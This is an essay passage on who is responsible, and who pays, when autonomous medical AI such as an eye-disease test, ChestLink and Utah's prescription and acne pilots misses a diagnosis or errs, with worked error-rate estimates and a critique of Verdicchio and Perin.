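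Accepting liability for the system's performance could also mean either that the company pays only if the software does worse than claimed, or that it pays for every harmful miss. In the trial, about 19% of the participants who were not recruited for their higher risk had the disease. At that rate, the system would miss the disease in about 25 of every 1,000 people it tests. If one in 500 of those missed patients suffered serious loss of sight and received $500,000, paying for every harmful miss would cost $25 per test, while paying only for underperformance would cost almost nothing as long as the software worked as advertised.

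No published court decision appears to have tested the promise. Until one does, or the company publishes its terms, the promise is better evidence of what the company thinks is fair than of what a patient would receive.

### One missed case

Suppose a 55-year-old woman has the test at her family doctor's practice in Iowa. The centre of one retina is swollen, but the swelling hardly shows in flat photographs. The result is negative, and the practice tells her to come back in a year. Ten months later her sight blurs, and a specialist finds permanent damage that earlier treatment would probably have limited.

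Neither the practice nor the company could have known that this result was wrong, but the company knew that the software would miss some people, and its own trial had shown that this kind of swelling can be invisible in flat photographs. If she had already complained of blurred vision by the time of the test, her doctor should have referred her whatever the result.

Her doctor can explain why the practice uses the test and how often it is wrong. The company's engineers can check which of the detectors responded to her photographs, a check that many black boxes do not allow. But she has never dealt with the company, so her doctor will probably have to ask on her behalf.

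Only the company can correct the software. In the trial, the software was locked, meaning it did not keep learning while in use, so Matthias's point about learning machines does not apply. A locked system will repeat the same mistake on similar eyes until the company updates it, but a single update can correct the mistake in every clinic. The company has to hear about the mistake first, though, and the specialist who finds the damage may not know that the woman ever had the test.

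The same error could have happened if the practice had sent her photographs to an ophthalmologist who read them with the help of AI and signed the report.

| | Autonomous test | Ophthalmologist signs the report |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have known? | The company knew the kind of error to expect, but not whom it would affect | The ophthalmologist, if the photographs showed enough |
| Who can explain? | The family doctor explains why she used the test, and the company explains the result | The ophthalmologist explains her own reading, but not the AI's |
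| Who corrects the system? | The company, if someone reports the case | The company, if the ophthalmologist or someone else reports the case |
| Who pays? | The company, if its promise covers the case or the woman proves her claim | The ophthalmologist or her employer, if she was negligent |

The ophthalmologist's signature gives the woman an obvious person to ask and to sue, but it might not have saved her sight. If competent colleagues would also have missed the swelling in those photographs, the ophthalmologist was probably not negligent, and the woman may receive nothing. She could be better off with the autonomous test if the company pays for every harmful miss.

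### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In Europe, an autonomous system called ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had a CE mark since 2022. It writes the final report on a chest X-ray when it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal, and leaves the rest to radiologists. The mark allows ChestLink to be sold in the EU for this use, but does not show how many hospitals have stopped checking its reports.

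As with the eye test, nobody reviews ChestLink's negative results. But ChestLink has to rule out many diseases, and some of them, such as lung cancer, can kill a patient before anyone takes another X-ray. It also usually replaces a radiologist's reading, whereas the eye test often reaches people who would otherwise have had no examination. A hospital therefore needs better evidence before it lets ChestLink work alone. The hospital can reduce the risk by letting ChestLink clear only the most obviously normal films, though this leaves more work for radiologists.

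ChestLink went on sale early enough to qualify for the AI Act's exemption for existing systems. A patient whose tumour it missed would have to prove a defect to win a product liability claim.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

A pilot scheme in Utah is the clearest recent attempt to insure an autonomous medical system, though it concerns treatment rather than diagnosis. Doctronic, an American company, has built a chatbot that renews prescriptions a doctor has already written. It checks the patient's identity and earlier prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and refers doubtful cases to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew prescriptions for controlled substances.

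In practice, doctors have been checking the system, although early headlines described it as working without them. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, a Hungarian news report on the American pilots, said in October 2026 that a doctor still had to approve every renewal. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the AI had worked alone, about 65 in every 1,000 patients would have received a renewal that the reviewing doctor did not support. Not all of these were errors. Slides from the State of Utah report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and that most of the disagreements involved mild risks.

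The company moves to the next phase one group of drugs at a time. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must first fill 250 prescriptions in the group, meet its benchmarks and get the office's approval. The AI can then send renewals straight to a pharmacist. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and continuing it required a new decision by the office.

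Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The insurer therefore probably pays only if a renewal falls below the standard of care, not whenever a patient has a bad reaction. Utah requires every company in the scheme to self-insure or buy cover for AI errors before it enrols a patient, and forbids broad disclaimers of liability for medical harm in the company's terms. Patients keep all their usual legal remedies. These requirements are better than a voluntary promise because a company cannot drop them and stay in the scheme.

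The doctors' position is more puzzling. A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, and the office's FAQ calls this person "an accountable practitioner" to whom the usual licensing standards still apply. But under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state will not enforce its rules on professional conduct against a doctor who only lends her name and has no direct contact with the patient. It would be unfair to discipline her for a renewal she never saw, but then the patient can learn very little from her name about who made the decision.

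Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that Alan Smith, who chairs the board but was speaking for himself, asked who would be liable for a harmful renewal. The state continued the pilot but removed two drugs from the list. Whether Doctronic needs the FDA's permission is also unsettled, and ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the company's executives would not say whether they had asked for it.

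A newer Utah pilot does involve diagnosis. Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has scored patients' acne from a face scan and prescribed creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then checks at least 10% each month. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and each had a 1% chance of being wrong, a random check of 100 would find no errors in about 37% of months. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would not be acceptable for cancer.

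### Verdicchio and Perin's case against full automation

Verdicchio and Perin consider four arguments against full automation in medicine. One is that people collect and label the data a system learns from, so it can never be completely reliable. Another is that medicine is partly an art, which needs intuition and creativity. They find neither decisive. Some systems may already be more accurate than professionals, and AI can produce surprising solutions, as when AlphaGo made a move in the board game Go that no expert expected.

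Verdicchio and Perin put more weight on security and explanation. An attacker can steal or corrupt a system's data, or change a few pixels in an image so that it looks the same to a person but the software classifies it differently. A doctor who uses a black-box system cannot tell the patient how it reached its result, which they think conflicts with the patient's right to an explanation and to informed consent. They conclude that AI may assist a doctor, but that she must take an active and responsible part in every decision.

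Under their "principle of confidence", people who work together may rely on each other to take proper care until there are clear signs that someone has not. A surgeon, for example, does not have to watch the anaesthetist constantly. Likewise, a doctor could normally rely on a diagnostic system, but she would have a duty to contradict it if she had concrete and serious doubts, or if someone was using it for a purpose it was not certified for. They also question the idea that responsibility simply moves from doctor to designer as automation increases, because so many people shape even an "autonomous" system.

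The security argument is a good reason to have someone who can read the image check it independently. It doesn't justify requiring a family doctor's signature on an eye test, because she cannot read the photograph, altered or not. She also could not explain the result to the woman with the swollen retina, beyond saying that the software found nothing. Verdicchio and Perin's requirement therefore makes sense only if a specialist takes part in every case, and a shortage of specialists is one of the reasons for using the test.

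Suppose 194 of 1,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy, as in the lower-risk part of the trial. If half of them see an ophthalmologist who finds 73% of cases, about 71 receive a diagnosis. If all of them take the autonomous test and it performs as it did in the trial, about 169 do. Some people would decline the test or have eyes that are hard to photograph, but the difference is large. Requiring a specialist could leave more people undiagnosed, and nobody would have to explain those cases because nobody would have made a decision about them.

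### Answering for the decision to deploy

People can be responsible for an autonomous system even if nobody decides each case. People chose to use it, set limits on which patients it could test and took on the job of monitoring it. They had time to study the error rate and compare the alternatives, whereas a doctor with a patient in front of her often doesn't. They meet the control and knowledge conditions for those decisions and can give reasons for them.

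Verdicchio and Perin could object that this explains a policy, while the patient wants to know why nobody found her disease. But a doctor who had simply followed a black box's advice could not tell her that either. In the eye test, the family doctor has nothing to add about the photograph, although she can still notice symptoms.

The reply is weaker when mistakes are serious and hard to reverse. Utah's AI office is sensibly less willing to test a system the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm would be to undo. The next annual test will often catch a missed case of moderate retinopathy before the patient loses any sight, but a patient with a missed lung cancer may not have a year to wait.

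The reply also depends on monitoring that can detect a problem. If the eye test worked as it did in the trial, a specialist who re-read 100 negative results would expect to find about three missed cases. If its sensitivity fell to 70%, perhaps because of a new camera, she would expect about seven, but a difference that small could easily be chance. With 400 negative results, she would expect 13 missed cases at the trial's sensitivity and 29 at 70%, a difference unlikely to be chance. A practice that tests ten people a week would need about a year to collect that many results, so the company or a public body would have to pool results from many practices. If nobody is given that job, the people who introduced the test are answerable for the omission.
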